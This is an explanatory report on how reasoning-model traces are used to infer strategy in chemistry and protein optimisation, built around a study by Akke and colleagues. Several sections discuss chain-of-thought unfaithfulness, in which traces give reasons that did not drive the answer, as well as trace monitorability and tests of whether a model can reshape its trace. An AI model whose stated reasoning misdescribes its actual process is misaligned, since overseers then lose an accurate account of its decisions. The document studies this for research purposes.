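# What reasoning-model traces reveal about problem-solving strategy in scientific tasks

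## What a reasoning trace is and how strategy is inferred from it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. Developers usually train this behavior through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the attempts with good scores. A trace about a chemistry problem might contain a list of candidate catalysts, a guess at a yield, a doubt about the guess and a decision to test something else first.

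Scientists have begun to let reasoning models choose experiments, optimise reactions and test hypotheses. A final score, such as the best yield after fifty runs, shows how well a model did but very little about how it chose its steps. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* that every side in the dispute over language models as optimisers focuses on performance, and nobody inspects the decision policy behind it. The trace seems to offer a way to do so, because it is in plain language and appears to contain the model's reasons. A strategy is a regular way of choosing the next step, such as testing near the best result so far or eliminating rival hypotheses. How much a trace reveals about strategy depends on what sort of text it is and how the reader analyses it.

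### How a trace comes about and feeds back

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. Software then draws one token using these probabilities and appends it to the text. Each sentence of the trace therefore becomes input to every later step. If the model miscopies a yield of 60% as 16%, later sentences can build on the wrong figure.

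A model doesn't necessarily reason only through the words it writes. While it writes its tenth sentence, the network also draws on the internal activations it computed for the first nine, and those activations hold more than the words express. A decision can be present in them before any sentence states it. Training doesn't aim at self-description either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. These abilities help with answers, but where the score depends on the answer alone, an accurate account of the model's own processing doesn't raise it.

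Scientific work usually takes many rounds. A language model can work through them as an agent, meaning that software runs it in a loop in which it calls tools, receives the results and continues. Whether the reasoning from one round reaches the next depends on the provider. OpenAI tells developers that its models from before GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. A turn is everything from a user's message to the finished reply. DeepSeek's Chinese-language guide, *thinking mode*, gives a different rule, under which the service adds earlier reasoning to the context if the request includes tools and ignores it otherwise. So if an experimenter sends each batch of results as a new message, a model in round three may have no access to the hypothesis it wrote down in round two. If the hypothesis then disappears from the trace, a reader could wrongly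 conclude that the model had rejected it.

### Four kinds of text that go by the name

The first is the raw thinking text, exactly as the model wrote it. Outsiders can get it from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Whoever runs the model can log every token, record the activations, or rewrite a sentence and let the model continue. DeepSeek's hosted service also returns the chain of thought, in a separate field described in *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw text from the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, and adds that its hosted models do not offer this.

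Outsiders get at best a summary of a closed model's trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and on most of the newer Claude models the summary is empty unless the developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and supplies summaries on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, each thought step similarly carries an encrypted signature and an optional summary that is off by default. A count of doubts, dead ends or reversals in a summary depends partly on what the summarizing model kept, even if, as Anthropic says, its summaries preserve the key ideas.

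A prompted trace is reasoning that a model writes because its instructions ask for it. Yao and colleagues made one version standard in 2022 with the ReAct format, in which the model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and receiving an observation. A simpler version just asks the model to think step by step. Any model, open or closed, can produce a prompted trace. With a reasoning model, though, the prompted text may come after a hidden thinking phase, so it could be a retelling of earlier reasoning. Anthropic also warns that several of its current models may refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the reply.

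The last type of record is the agent's log, which lists the tool calls, their inputs and the results. The scaffold (the software and prompts around the model) records these, so anyone who runs the agent has them, whichever model it uses. Readers can use the log to check what the agent did without trusting the model's own account, but the log doesn't include the agent's reasons.

Studies do not always separate raw traces from summaries. Akke and colleagues ran five models. Under the providers' rules, the traces from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can only have been summaries, while Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 are open-weight models whose raw text is available. Results pooled across the five therefore rest on two kinds of evidence. Sonnet 4.6's summaries are also more detailed in their first few lines than in the rest.

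### A chemist, three ligands and three temperatures

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction that needs a ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst and tunes its behaviour. She has ligands A, B and C and can run the reaction at 90, 105 or 120 °C, but she can't test all nine combinations. Ligand A has given 40% at 90 °C and 60% at 105 °C. She could exploit what she knows by running A at 120 °C, or explore by running ligand C, which she knows nothing about yet.

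Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method for making this choice repeatedly. It uses a surrogate model and an acquisition function. The surrogate model is an easily computed statistical stand-in for the experiment. It is fitted to the results so far and predicts a yield $\mu$ for every untried combination, with an uncertainty $\sigma$ that is small near points the chemist has measured and large far from them. The acquisition function combines $\mu$ and $\sigma$ into a score, and the chemist runs the combination with the highest score. She then adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and repeats.

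Here are two of her options, with invented numbers:

| Next run | Predicted yield $\mu$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Upper confidence bound | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 120 °C | 64 | 4 | 72 | 4.3 |
| C at 90 °C | 50 | 15 | 80 | 2.3 |

The upper confidence bound adds a bonus for uncertainty, $\mu + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$. With $\beta = 4$, the value that Akke and colleagues use, the bonus is twice the uncertainty, and C wins. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a run would beat the best yield so far, $f^\star = 60$, with any shortfall counted as zero:

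$$\text{EI} = (\mu - f^\star)\,\Phi(Z) + \sigma\,\phi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{\mu - f^\star}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. On this rule A wins. A greedy rule, which looks only at $\mu$, picks A too. So might a chemist who simply changes one variable at a time from her best run. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible yield at random for each option and takes the higher, would pick C in about 18% of draws if the two predictions are independent.

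All but the second-to-last of these rules use beliefs about yields, but they act on those beliefs differently. Akke and colleagues find the Bayesian method useful as a yardstick for language models because it represents beliefs in the surrogate and policy in the acquisition function, so a researcher can examine each separately. They do not claim that the Bayesian policy is the best one. The example also shows why it is hard to infer strategy from behaviour alone. A run of A at 120 °C fits at least three different rules, and telling them apart requires observing many choices. A stated reason would identify the rule immediately if a researcher could know that it was honest.

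### Three claims about a trace

Suppose a reasoning model in the chemist's place produces a trace containing the sentence "ligand C is untested, so a run there would be the most informative", and then picks C at 90 °C. A researcher might conclude that the trace correlates with behaviour, meaning that sentences like this tend to come before choices of untested ligands. A stronger conclusion is that the trace accurately records what caused the choice, so the model did pick C because it lacked data on it. A third is that the trace is itself a cause, and the model would have chosen something else without the sentence.

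Each can hold without the others. Suppose the model always picks the last ligand in the list, and the untested ligands happen to be listed last. Mentions of untested ligands will then accompany choices of untested ligands across runs, but the stated reason will always be false. Or suppose the missing data had already led the model to choose C before it wrote the first word of the trace. The stated reason is then true, but deleting the sentence that gives it would not change the choice. Finally, a miscopied yield in the trace can steer the model away from ligand A when the stated reason is a wish to explore, so the text causes the choice but misdescribes it.

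For many purposes, such as predicting a model's behaviour, correlation is enough. OpenAI measures "monitorability", or whether a second model can infer safety-relevant properties of behaviour from a trace. Across 13 evaluations in 24 environments, monitors that read the trace were substantially more informative than monitors that saw only actions.

The second claim is called faithfulness. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, define it as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model actually used. Nobody can inspect those mechanisms directly in any detail, so the researchers looked for inconsistencies. They asked models pairs of questions that differed only in the order of the two things compared, so that answering yes to both or no to both was a contradiction. One question asked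 Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina. The model reasoned from hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. With the names swapped, the same reasoning gives yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. The reason given in the trace that the researchers print is that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

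Each of those traces reads well by itself, and the problem shows only when the two are compared. Over 4,834 pairs, the share that met the criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. These rates leave out milder cases because the criteria require accuracy on the two versions to differ by at least half. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a trace to be a faithful account of internal computation. They have not settled what causes what, since a reworded question may lead the model to recall different facts, and those facts may then produce the answer. Against this explanation, they found that the bias towards yes or no was partly encoded in the network's activations before the reasoning began.

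### What people can tell about their own thinking

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models. In a think-aloud protocol, a subject says whatever comes to mind while working on a task, and the experimenter transcribes and analyses the speech. Ericsson and Simon developed the theory behind this method in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can voice what is in their short-term memory, and that doing so may slow the work but largely doesn't change its course. Asking people to explain themselves is riskier, because producing an explanation is extra work that can change the process. Asking after the task is riskier still, because people then fill gaps in memory by inference.

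In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued for distrusting people's explanations of their own judgments. In their best-known study, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using a general theory of what would be plausible, rather than by observing their own thinking.

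The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of statement. Ericsson and Simon trust reports of what the speaker is attending to, such as "I am comparing 105 with 120 degrees." Nisbett and Wilson doubt explanations, such as "I chose 120 because bulky ligands need heat." Traces contain both kinds, often in the same line.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that chain of thought is at least analogous to a person thinking out loud, since in both cases the stated steps feed back into the reasoning. The text is also already in whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities attached, so researchers don't have to decode them from activations. But he cautions that chains of thought are often inaccurate about the reasoning process, as experiments with biased prompts had already suggested, and are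 likely to omit much of what matters. If a system doesn't use a chain of thought to reason, any chain that researchers extract from it plays no role in the system, so there is little reason to expect the chain to match its reasoning. A provider's summary has a similar weakness because, according to Anthropic, the model doing the thinking never receives the summary.

Ericsson and Simon's confidence in verbal reports also rested on a theory of human memory, and there is no comparably established theory of which parts of a network's processing reach its text. The worry that people tidy up their accounts for listeners may apply less to models. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.4 Thinking can shape its trace on instruction, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase, and it succeeded 0.3% of the time for traces 10,000 characters long. Poor control over style is some evidence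 against deliberate concealment, but it is hardly evidence of accuracy, since people in the stocking study gave wrong explanations without concealing anything.

### Five ways from text to strategy

Hand coding comes from the psychologists. Two or more readers label each passage from an agreed list (proposes a hypothesis, tests near the best result, abandons a ligand) and calculate how often they agree beyond chance. Good agreement shows that the moves are in the text. The method is slow, but readers notice things that aren't on the list. Arcuschin and colleagues read 227 pairs of questions by hand and found the main patterns (altered facts and switched arguments) before they automated the labelling. When OpenAI's monitorability scores fell on one set of tests, manual review suggested that much of the fall came from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader.

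A judge model, which is a second language model given written instructions, can replace human readers and label tens of thousands of traces. Its labels can establish how often a move occurs and how that varies across models or conditions. Their reliability depends on how fine the categories are. Arcuschin and colleagues' two judges agreed in 99.3% of responses on whether a chain of reasoning supported yes or no, but agreed only moderately on the finer patterns of unfaithfulness. Akke and colleagues' judge has a harder task. It reads a trace and assigns each option, such as a ligand or a temperature, a probability of belonging to the best combination. Because it rates each variable separately, a thought like "120 °C is good, but only with ligand C" is lost. Two judges may also agree because they share a misreading, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

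Labelling steps loses their order, which a graph can recover. The researcher makes each step a node and links it to any later step that uses, tests or withdraws it. In the chemist's case, a chain might run from the hypothesis that "bulky ligands do better" to a run with C, then to a poor yield, then to the withdrawal of the hypothesis. Another trace might contain the same hypothesis and the same poor yield with no link between them, and its graph would show testing without revision. The method can establish how the written argument is organised, but not whether the network's computation relied on an earlier step, because a link records only an annotator's judgement that one sentence refers to another.

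These methods all use only the text of the trace. Comparing the trace with the model's actions is the first method that can test whether the text correlates with behaviour. Akke and colleagues compare the beliefs a judge reads from a trace with beliefs estimated only from the experiments the model chose. The two can differ sharply in individual cases. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples in which an agent correctly reports that a wall blocks a direction and then moves in that direction. Three examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that an agent may not act on a correct statement in its trace.

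The same paper also compares the text with the network's internal state, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read facts from activations. Before the reasoning, probes could recover whether the agent held a key and whether a door was open with 100% accuracy. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key and 88.6% for the door, while a model of the agent's preferences improved at predicting its action, from 29.2% to 45.2% accuracy. These results are correlational, but something relevant to the choice seems to develop while the model writes, even as some facts about the world become harder to recover.

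To find out what causes a model's answer or choice, researchers have to change one thing and observe the effect. They can change the input, as Arcuschin and colleagues did when they swapped the names in a question. If the answer shifts but the change doesn't appear in the trace, the trace has left out a cause. Tests with planted hints work the same way. Researchers can also change the history an agent sees. When Akke and colleagues removed the table of past results from an agent's prompt, its choices became more exploratory, which pointed to a cause that the intentions stated in its traces would not have revealed. Finally, researchers can cut short or corrupt the trace itself, which directly tests whether the written reasoning produces the answer.

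This last test requires control over the model's own thinking text, which outsiders don't have with closed models. Anthropic's service rebuilds the original reasoning from an encrypted copy and ignores any text a developer puts in place of an omitted block. OpenAI returns earlier reasoning only as opaque items. Outside researchers can edit a summary or a prompted trace from such a model, but only the company can run the experiment on the hidden reasoning. Published tests of whether raw traces cause answers therefore mostly use open-weight models or come from the developers themselves.

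## Beliefs read from traces in reaction and protein optimisation

In a September 2026 preprint, Akke and colleagues quantified the reasoning traces of five language models across thousands of simulated experimental campaigns. They used a judge model to read beliefs from the traces, compared those beliefs with the models' choices, and checked whether the beliefs changed as a rational experimenter's would.

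### Seven datasets and five models

Each dataset in the study is a table of known results. When a model proposes an experiment, software looks up the outcome in the table, so the study involved no new reactions.

| Dataset | What the model combines | Candidates | Batch | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrpB | Amino acids at four sites of an enzyme | 159,129 | 10 | 100 |
| GB1 | Amino acids at four sites of a binding protein | 149,361 | 10 | 100 |
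| Tripeptides | Three amino acids in a self-assembling peptide | 8,000 | 5 | 50 |
| OER | Up to four metals in a catalyst | 2,121 | 5 | 50 |
| Direct arylation | Base, ligand, solvent, temperature, concentration | 1,728 | 5 | 50 |
| Aryl amination | Aryl halide, additive, base, ligand | 792 | 5 | 50 |
| NFA | Three fragments of a solar-cell molecule | 301 | 3 | 30 |

Every campaign lasts ten rounds. In each round, the model receives background information, the results so far and the allowed values of each component, then proposes a batch of new combinations. Even in the smallest dataset, a campaign covers only about 10% of the candidates, and in the two protein datasets it covers less than 0.1%.

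The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, so at least GPT-5.4 is no longer current. Each model ran with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and as an agent with a tool that fits a statistical model to the results and ranks the untried candidates. Akke and colleagues ran each combination of dataset, model, prompt and configuration with 15 random seeds. This took about 100,000 calls, cost roughly $2,400 and produced about 40,000 traces. The belief analysis uses 13,484 of them, from models with reasoning on and no tool. It leaves out the OER catalysts because their mixing ratios don't divide easily into separate values that a model could favour or reject.

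### The same task with and without the chemistry

The prompt comes in three modes. The default mode names the reaction and every reagent and adds simple chemical descriptions. The alias mode keeps the descriptions but replaces the names with labels such as "ligand4". The blind mode removes all the chemistry. In direct arylation, for example, the twelve ligands become vehicles such as Minivan and Scooter, and the bases and solvents become plants and animals. For proteins and peptides, the alias mode hides only the identity of the protein and keeps the real names of the amino acids, because models recognise them from almost any description.

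The table of results stays the same in all three modes, so a consistent difference in behaviour must come from what the prompt reveals. On an eighth dataset, on perovskites, every model in default mode proposed one of the three best candidates in its first batch, before seeing any results. The models stopped doing so when the names were removed. Akke and colleagues concluded from this that the models had memorised the published results, and dropped the dataset from the benchmark.

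Names can also lead a model to worse choices. The best ligand for the direct arylation is CgMe-PPh, which rarely appears in the literature, while X-Phos is the most widely cited strong ligand for this class of reaction. CgMe-PPh appeared in 48.5% of GPT-5.4's selections in blind mode, 22.3% in alias mode and 5.6% in default mode, while X-Phos rose from 12.3% in blind mode to 63.3% in default mode. In its traces, GPT-5.4 sometimes labels CgMe-PPh "unknown, high risk", which may explain the shift. But the comparison between modes establishes that the name affects the choice, even without the traces.

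Akke and colleagues measured how quickly each campaign found good candidates, on a scale where random selection scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1. Compared with blind mode, prior chemical knowledge was worth about one extra batch of experiments on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. In default mode, the language models beat the best statistical method on the tripeptides and the solar-cell molecules, but did worse than it on other datasets. No configuration decisively beat the average of the statistical methods across all seven datasets. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026), a preprint from the same month, has a more favourable title.

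### From a trace to a stated belief

A performance score doesn't show whether a model ignores its results or reads too much into them. To find out, Akke and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the trace and identify what the model believed before and after each batch.

The judge handles one component at a time, such as the ligand, base or solvent. For the ligand, it receives the list of twelve ligands and the text the model wrote in that round. It is instructed to give each ligand the probability that the model considers it the single best choice, with the twelve probabilities adding up to 1. It should estimate the belief the text expresses and ignore both its own opinion and the truth. If the total is within 5% of 1, software rescales the probabilities. Otherwise the judge tries again. The probabilities for all the components are the model's stated beliefs for that round.

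The judge often has to rely heavily on its own interpretation of the text. In one printed trace, from the first round of an agent campaign, Qwen3.5 calls BrettPhos and X-Phos famous ligands for such reactions, then proposes five experiments with five different ligands for diversity. One of the five is PPh3, which the model describes as standard, and it isn't clear how much probability the judge should assign to it. In the same trace, the model discusses a reaction that forms a carbon–nitrogen bond, although the printed prompt for these reagents specifies a carbon–carbon bond. Either the model misread its task or the researchers later changed the prompt. In both cases, a judge that follows its instructions would record the resulting beliefs.

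The judge also receives each model's visible answer along with the trace. The prompt requires every model to include a "Reasoning" and a "Strategy" passage in that answer, so a stated belief may come from the model's working text, from the explanation it gave afterwards, or from both.

### Raw text from three models and summaries from two

Outsiders can't get the raw reasoning of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the judge had at most a summary to read. Akke and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a thinking budget of 25,000 tokens, but according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, this budget limits the full reasoning in Claude 4 models, not the summary, so the judge may have seen only a small part of what Sonnet 4.6 wrote.

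This weakens some of the smaller findings. GPT-5.4 named CgMe-PPh in only 22.7% of rounds, and in 20% of its campaigns it never did. The summarising model could have dropped passing mentions, so these figures may understate how often GPT-5.4 considered the ligand. Akke and colleagues also tested agreement between judges by giving the same material to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-8B, whose scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at above 0.8. But they used only GPT-5.4's text on direct arylation, so the test shows that judges agree about summaries and visible explanations. A long raw trace full of false starts may be harder to score consistently.

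### How well the beliefs match the truth

Akke and colleagues also compared the stated beliefs with the full table of results. They called a value strong if its average result was in the top third for its component. A strong value had a higher stated belief than a weak one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin is modest, but a model that has tested a tiny part of the space can't be expected to predict the rest well.

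Calibration was also poor. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome, was about 0.30. The average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency was about 0.29. Akke and colleagues interpret these figures as clear overconfidence in the models, the judge or both.

The figures don't establish that under the paper's own definitions. A stated belief is the probability that a value is the single best one, so the beliefs for one component add up to 1, but a third of all values count as strong. A judge that gave each of twenty amino acids a belief of 0.05, expressing no confidence in any of them, would score about 0.30 and 0.28 on the same two measures. There is better evidence that the beliefs express doubt poorly. They were hardly more spread out when a statistical estimate of uncertainty was higher (the correlation was about 0.1), although Akke and colleagues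 caution that the judge or the estimation method could be responsible.

### Beliefs estimated from choices

The action belief ignores the text and uses only the batch that the model proposed. If a component has $n$ possible values, the batch contains $b$ experiments, and the value $v$ appears in $c(v)$ of them, the formula simplifies to

$$q(v) = \frac{c(v) + 1}{n + b}.$$

The added 1 keeps the action belief above zero for values the model left out. With twelve ligands and a batch of five experiments, a ligand that appears three times gets 4/17, or 0.24, and one that doesn't appear gets 1/17, or 0.06. Even if all five experiments use X-Phos, its action belief reaches only 0.35. Action beliefs are therefore much flatter than stated beliefs can be, so the two can be compared in pattern but not in size.

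The two kinds of belief correlated strongly over 13,484 traces, with a Pearson correlation of 0.76. When Akke and colleagues compared only the rank order of the values, the correlation fell to 0.55, which suggests that the text and the choices agree more on the clear favourites than on the order of the many weak options. Almost three quarters of the individual beliefs concern amino acids, because those components have twenty values each, so the pooled figure mostly reflects the protein and peptide tasks.

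### Whether the judge copied the final picks

The correlation may be circular. A trace often ends with the experiments the model has chosen, and one of the printed examples from Qwen3.5 closes with the heading "Final batch of 5" and the full list. The visible answer also contains the list. A judge could produce a strong correlation by ignoring the reasoning and giving high probabilities to whatever is on the list.

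Akke and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the agreement, but offer two replies. First, in 35% of batches, a value with the highest stated belief never appeared among the picks. In one case, a model was deciding between concentrations of 0.1 and 0.153, and the judge gave 0.153 a belief of 0.45 even though the batch didn't include it. Second, picks for which a judge could extract no hypothesis from the trace, about 19% of the total, received an average belief of 0.14, compared with 0.32 for picks with a stated hypothesis.

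Both replies are good evidence that the judge did more than copy, but they don't show how much it still copied. An average of 0.14 is well above an even share in the large components (0.05 for an amino acid, 0.08 for a ligand), as one would expect if the judge assigned some extra belief to values because they were on the list. A more direct test would remove the final list from the text before the judge reads it, or give the judge only the list, and measure how much of the correlation remains. Until someone does this, 0.76 is best treated as an upper estimate of how well the reasoning alone matches the choices.

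### How a rational belief moves

The next step needs a standard for how beliefs should change. Suppose the chemist thinks ligands A and C are equally likely to be the better one, and a test run identifies the better ligand 80% of the time. The run favours A, so by the rules of probability her belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Before she repeats the test, she can calculate that the next run has a 0.68 probability of favouring A, which would raise her belief to 0.94, and a 0.32 probability of favouring C, which would lower it to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is 0.8, the same as her current belief.

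This is the martingale property. For a rational agent, the expected value of the next belief equals the present belief:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at } t] = b_t.$$

The chemist knows that her belief will change, and may know roughly by how much, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. If she expected it to rise, she should have raised it already. If she had jumped to 0.95 after the first run, later results would have tended to lower her belief.

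*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this property into a test for language models. He and colleagues plot each change in belief against the belief before the change and fit a straight line. The line's slope, the martingale score, should be zero for a rational agent. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they do after over-reaction. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment.

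Akke and colleagues add a statistic from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty the agent gets rid of. For one component,

$$\text{movement} = \sum_v (b'_v - b_v)^2, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = 1 - \sum_v b_v^2,$$

where $b$ is the belief before an update and $b'$ the belief after it. Uncertainty is zero when all the belief is on one value, and highest when the belief is evenly spread. Expanding the square in the movement gives $\sum b'^2_v - 2\sum b_v b'_v + \sum b_v^2$. By the martingale property $b'$ equals $b$ on average, so the middle term averages $-2\sum b_v^2$. What remains is the average of $\sum b'^2_v - \sum b_v^2$, which is exactly the fall in uncertainty. A rational agent's movement and uncertainty reduction are therefore equal on average, and any surplus is called excess movement.

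An agent might start with beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three ligands. After a good result with the first ligand, the beliefs change to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The movement is $0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14$, and uncertainty falls from 0.62 to 0.34. A poor result then returns the beliefs to their starting values, which adds another 0.14 and brings total movement to 0.28, with no net reduction in uncertainty. One such reversal does not show that the agent is overreacting, since a rational chemist will sometimes get a misleading result and later correct for it. If movement exceeds uncertainty reduction on average over many campaigns, the agent is changing its beliefs more than its evidence justifies.

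The two diagnostics are less independent than they look. For a single update, the excess movement is $-2\sum b_v (b'_v - b_v)$, so it is positive whenever belief moves away from the values that had most of it. The same sum is the numerator of the martingale slope, because the changes within a component always sum to zero. When both diagnostics are computed on the same uncorrected beliefs, they must therefore agree in direction, so their agreement is not extra confirmation.

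### Noise that resembles over-reaction

Both diagnostics assume that the researcher knows the model's beliefs exactly, but a judge only estimates them. Suppose a model's belief in X-Phos is 0.4 in every round, and the judge reads 0.5 in round three. The reading will probably fall in round four, and it will look as if a high belief has dropped. A reading that is too low will probably be followed by a rise. The fitted slope becomes negative although the model's belief never changed, and each fluctuation in the readings adds movement without reducing uncertainty. If the reading errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the true beliefs have variance $V$, a perfectly rational agent gets a slope of about $-\sigma^2/(V+\sigma^2)$, so noise alone can make it look over-reactive. Akke and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.8 with spotting this bias during a search for bugs, though the fix it proposed was not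 sufficient.

To correct the slope, they relate the change between rounds three and four to the belief read in round two, because an error in the round-three reading is unrelated to the round-two reading. To correct the excess movement, they estimate the noise from the tendency of successive changes to reverse, then subtract it. This works because an error in round three pushes one change up and the next one down by the same amount. Genuine over-reaction also produces reversals, so the subtraction probably removes some of the real effect too.

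To check the method, they simulated an agent that updates its beliefs by the exact rules of probability and added reading errors about as large as those they estimated for the judge. Over 300 simulated campaigns, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the uncorrected excess movement was +0.024, both of which would wrongly indicate that the agent over-reacts. After correction, the slope was +0.002 and the excess movement was −0.001, and both intervals included zero.

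The correction assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one round to the next. If a model spends three rounds testing one ligand, the judge might overrate that ligand in all three rounds but not afterwards. The correction wouldn't remove an error that lasts several rounds and then fades, so it would still look like over-reaction. The simulation doesn't cover this case because it adds independent noise to known beliefs instead of having a judge read them from text.

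### Over-reaction between rounds, entrenchment within them

With the correction in place, all five models over-reacted to new results on all six datasets and in all three prompt modes. Excess movement was positive and the slope negative at every step. Beliefs moved most after the first batch, about three times as far as in a typical later round. Action beliefs gave the same result, so the finding doesn't depend on the judge's reading of the text. It also holds for the three open-weight models, so it doesn't depend on summaries.

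The cause of the pattern is less certain. An agent that starts out too sure of its favourites and then learns sensibly from the data will also retreat from them, which registers as excess movement. In blind mode, for example, a model has no good reason to prefer a Minivan to a Scooter before the first results arrive, so any preference the judge reads into the opening trace is likely to shrink. Initial overconfidence could explain part of the large first swing, and perhaps some of the later movement as the overconfidence fades.

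He et al. had reported the opposite pattern. They tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. A judge model scored the belief at each stage of the reasoning. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. It averaged 0.10 per reasoning step on the contested opinions and 0.04 in forecasting. Forecasts were also less accurate when the slope was further from zero. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average slope over all tasks only from 0.075 to 0.072.

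He and colleagues didn't correct for noise, but this can't explain the disagreement, because independent reading errors push the slope down. Entrenchment in their data may therefore be somewhat stronger than they reported. A better explanation is that the two studies measure different updates. In the *Martingale Score* experiments, the models received no new evidence between one belief and the next and only went on reasoning, whereas in the optimisation campaigns a new batch of results arrived before each new belief. In the same campaign, a model could grow more confident in a favourite while it thinks, then drop it too readily when the results come in. Akke and colleagues take only one set of beliefs from each trace, so they can't measure drift within a trace. The models also differ. Those in the earlier study date from 2025 or before, and He and colleagues did not systematically examine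 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason.

Akke and colleagues conclude that belief dynamics "rule out entrenchment" towards priors. This is true of entrenchment as the slope defines it, but that definition is narrow. A model that never changed its beliefs would score exactly zero on both diagnostics, because it would show no predictable movement. A single value also adds almost nothing to either measure if the model's belief in it stays near zero, as would happen if GPT-5.4's belief in CgMe-PPh started there and didn't move for ten rounds. Averaged over all values, GPT-5.4 over-reacted to its data, yet in the same campaigns it kept passing over the best ligand in the table because of its name.

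## Stated and actual exploration in reaction and protein optimisation

The same traces contain plans as well as beliefs. Akke and colleagues had their judge model list the hypotheses in each trace from the first five rounds of a campaign and label them by purpose. A claim that a ligand was strong counted as exploitation, a suggestion to try a ligand because it was untested counted as exploration, and a warning against a ligand counted as avoidance. The average trace contained about seven clearly labelled hypotheses, of which roughly 45% were exploitative, 40% exploratory and 15% avoiding. Of 11,081 traces, 92% invoked exploration.

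The models also appeared to act on these plans. Of 26,920 exploratory hypotheses, 94% named at least one value, such as a ligand or a temperature, that the model then selected. In 78% of them, at least one selected value had no exploitative hypothesis behind it, so these were not simply exploitative choices relabelled as exploration. Even so, the batches explored less than random selection would have. Batches were also no more novel when the model stated a stronger intent to explore.

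### How much the 94% figure shows

The paper gives no chance level for the 94%, and chance alone could produce a high figure. If a trace recommends trying electron-rich ligands, the judge lists every ligand with that property. If it lists four of the twelve, a batch of five runs with randomly chosen ligands would include at least one of the four 87% of the time. For a hypothesis about a single ligand, the figure would be 35%. How far the models exceeded chance therefore depends on how many values a typical hypothesis covers.

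What a model writes about a value clearly predicts whether it will use that value. Depending on the model and prompt, values backed by an exploitative hypothesis entered the batch roughly 80 to 90% of the time, those backed by an exploratory hypothesis 70 to 85%, and those the model warned against 10 to 20%. As with the stated beliefs, some of this agreement may come from the judge seeing the final picks.

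### Three measures of exploration

To measure what the models did, Akke and colleagues used three quantities that need no judge.

Novelty is the share of components in which a proposed combination $x$ differs from the most similar combination in the history $H$. With $N$ components,

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\min_{h \in H}\,\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_i \neq h_i],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.

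Rarity measures how seldom the model has used each value before. It applies the action-belief formula to the whole history instead of one batch. A value the model has used $c$ times in $m$ experiments therefore gets $q = (c+1)/(m+n)$, where $n$ is again the number of possible values. Rarity is the average of $-\log q$ over the components, scaled so its maximum is 1.

Coverage gain is the increase in the fraction of all values that the model has tried at least once.

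The three can differ. In the direct arylation task, each run has five components, with 26 possible values in total. If a chemist repeats her best run with a ligand she has never used, novelty is at most 0.2, because only one of the five components has changed, and coverage gain is 1/26, or about 0.04. If she instead combines one value from each of five earlier runs, novelty can reach 0.8, but coverage gain is zero because she has already used every value.

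All three measures tend to drift during a campaign, so Akke and colleagues subtract the score that a random pick among the untested candidates would get, which makes zero equal to chance. When the prompt included the chemistry, the reasoning models scored about 0.3 below chance on novelty. In a task with four components, this means they changed a little over one component fewer than a random pick would.

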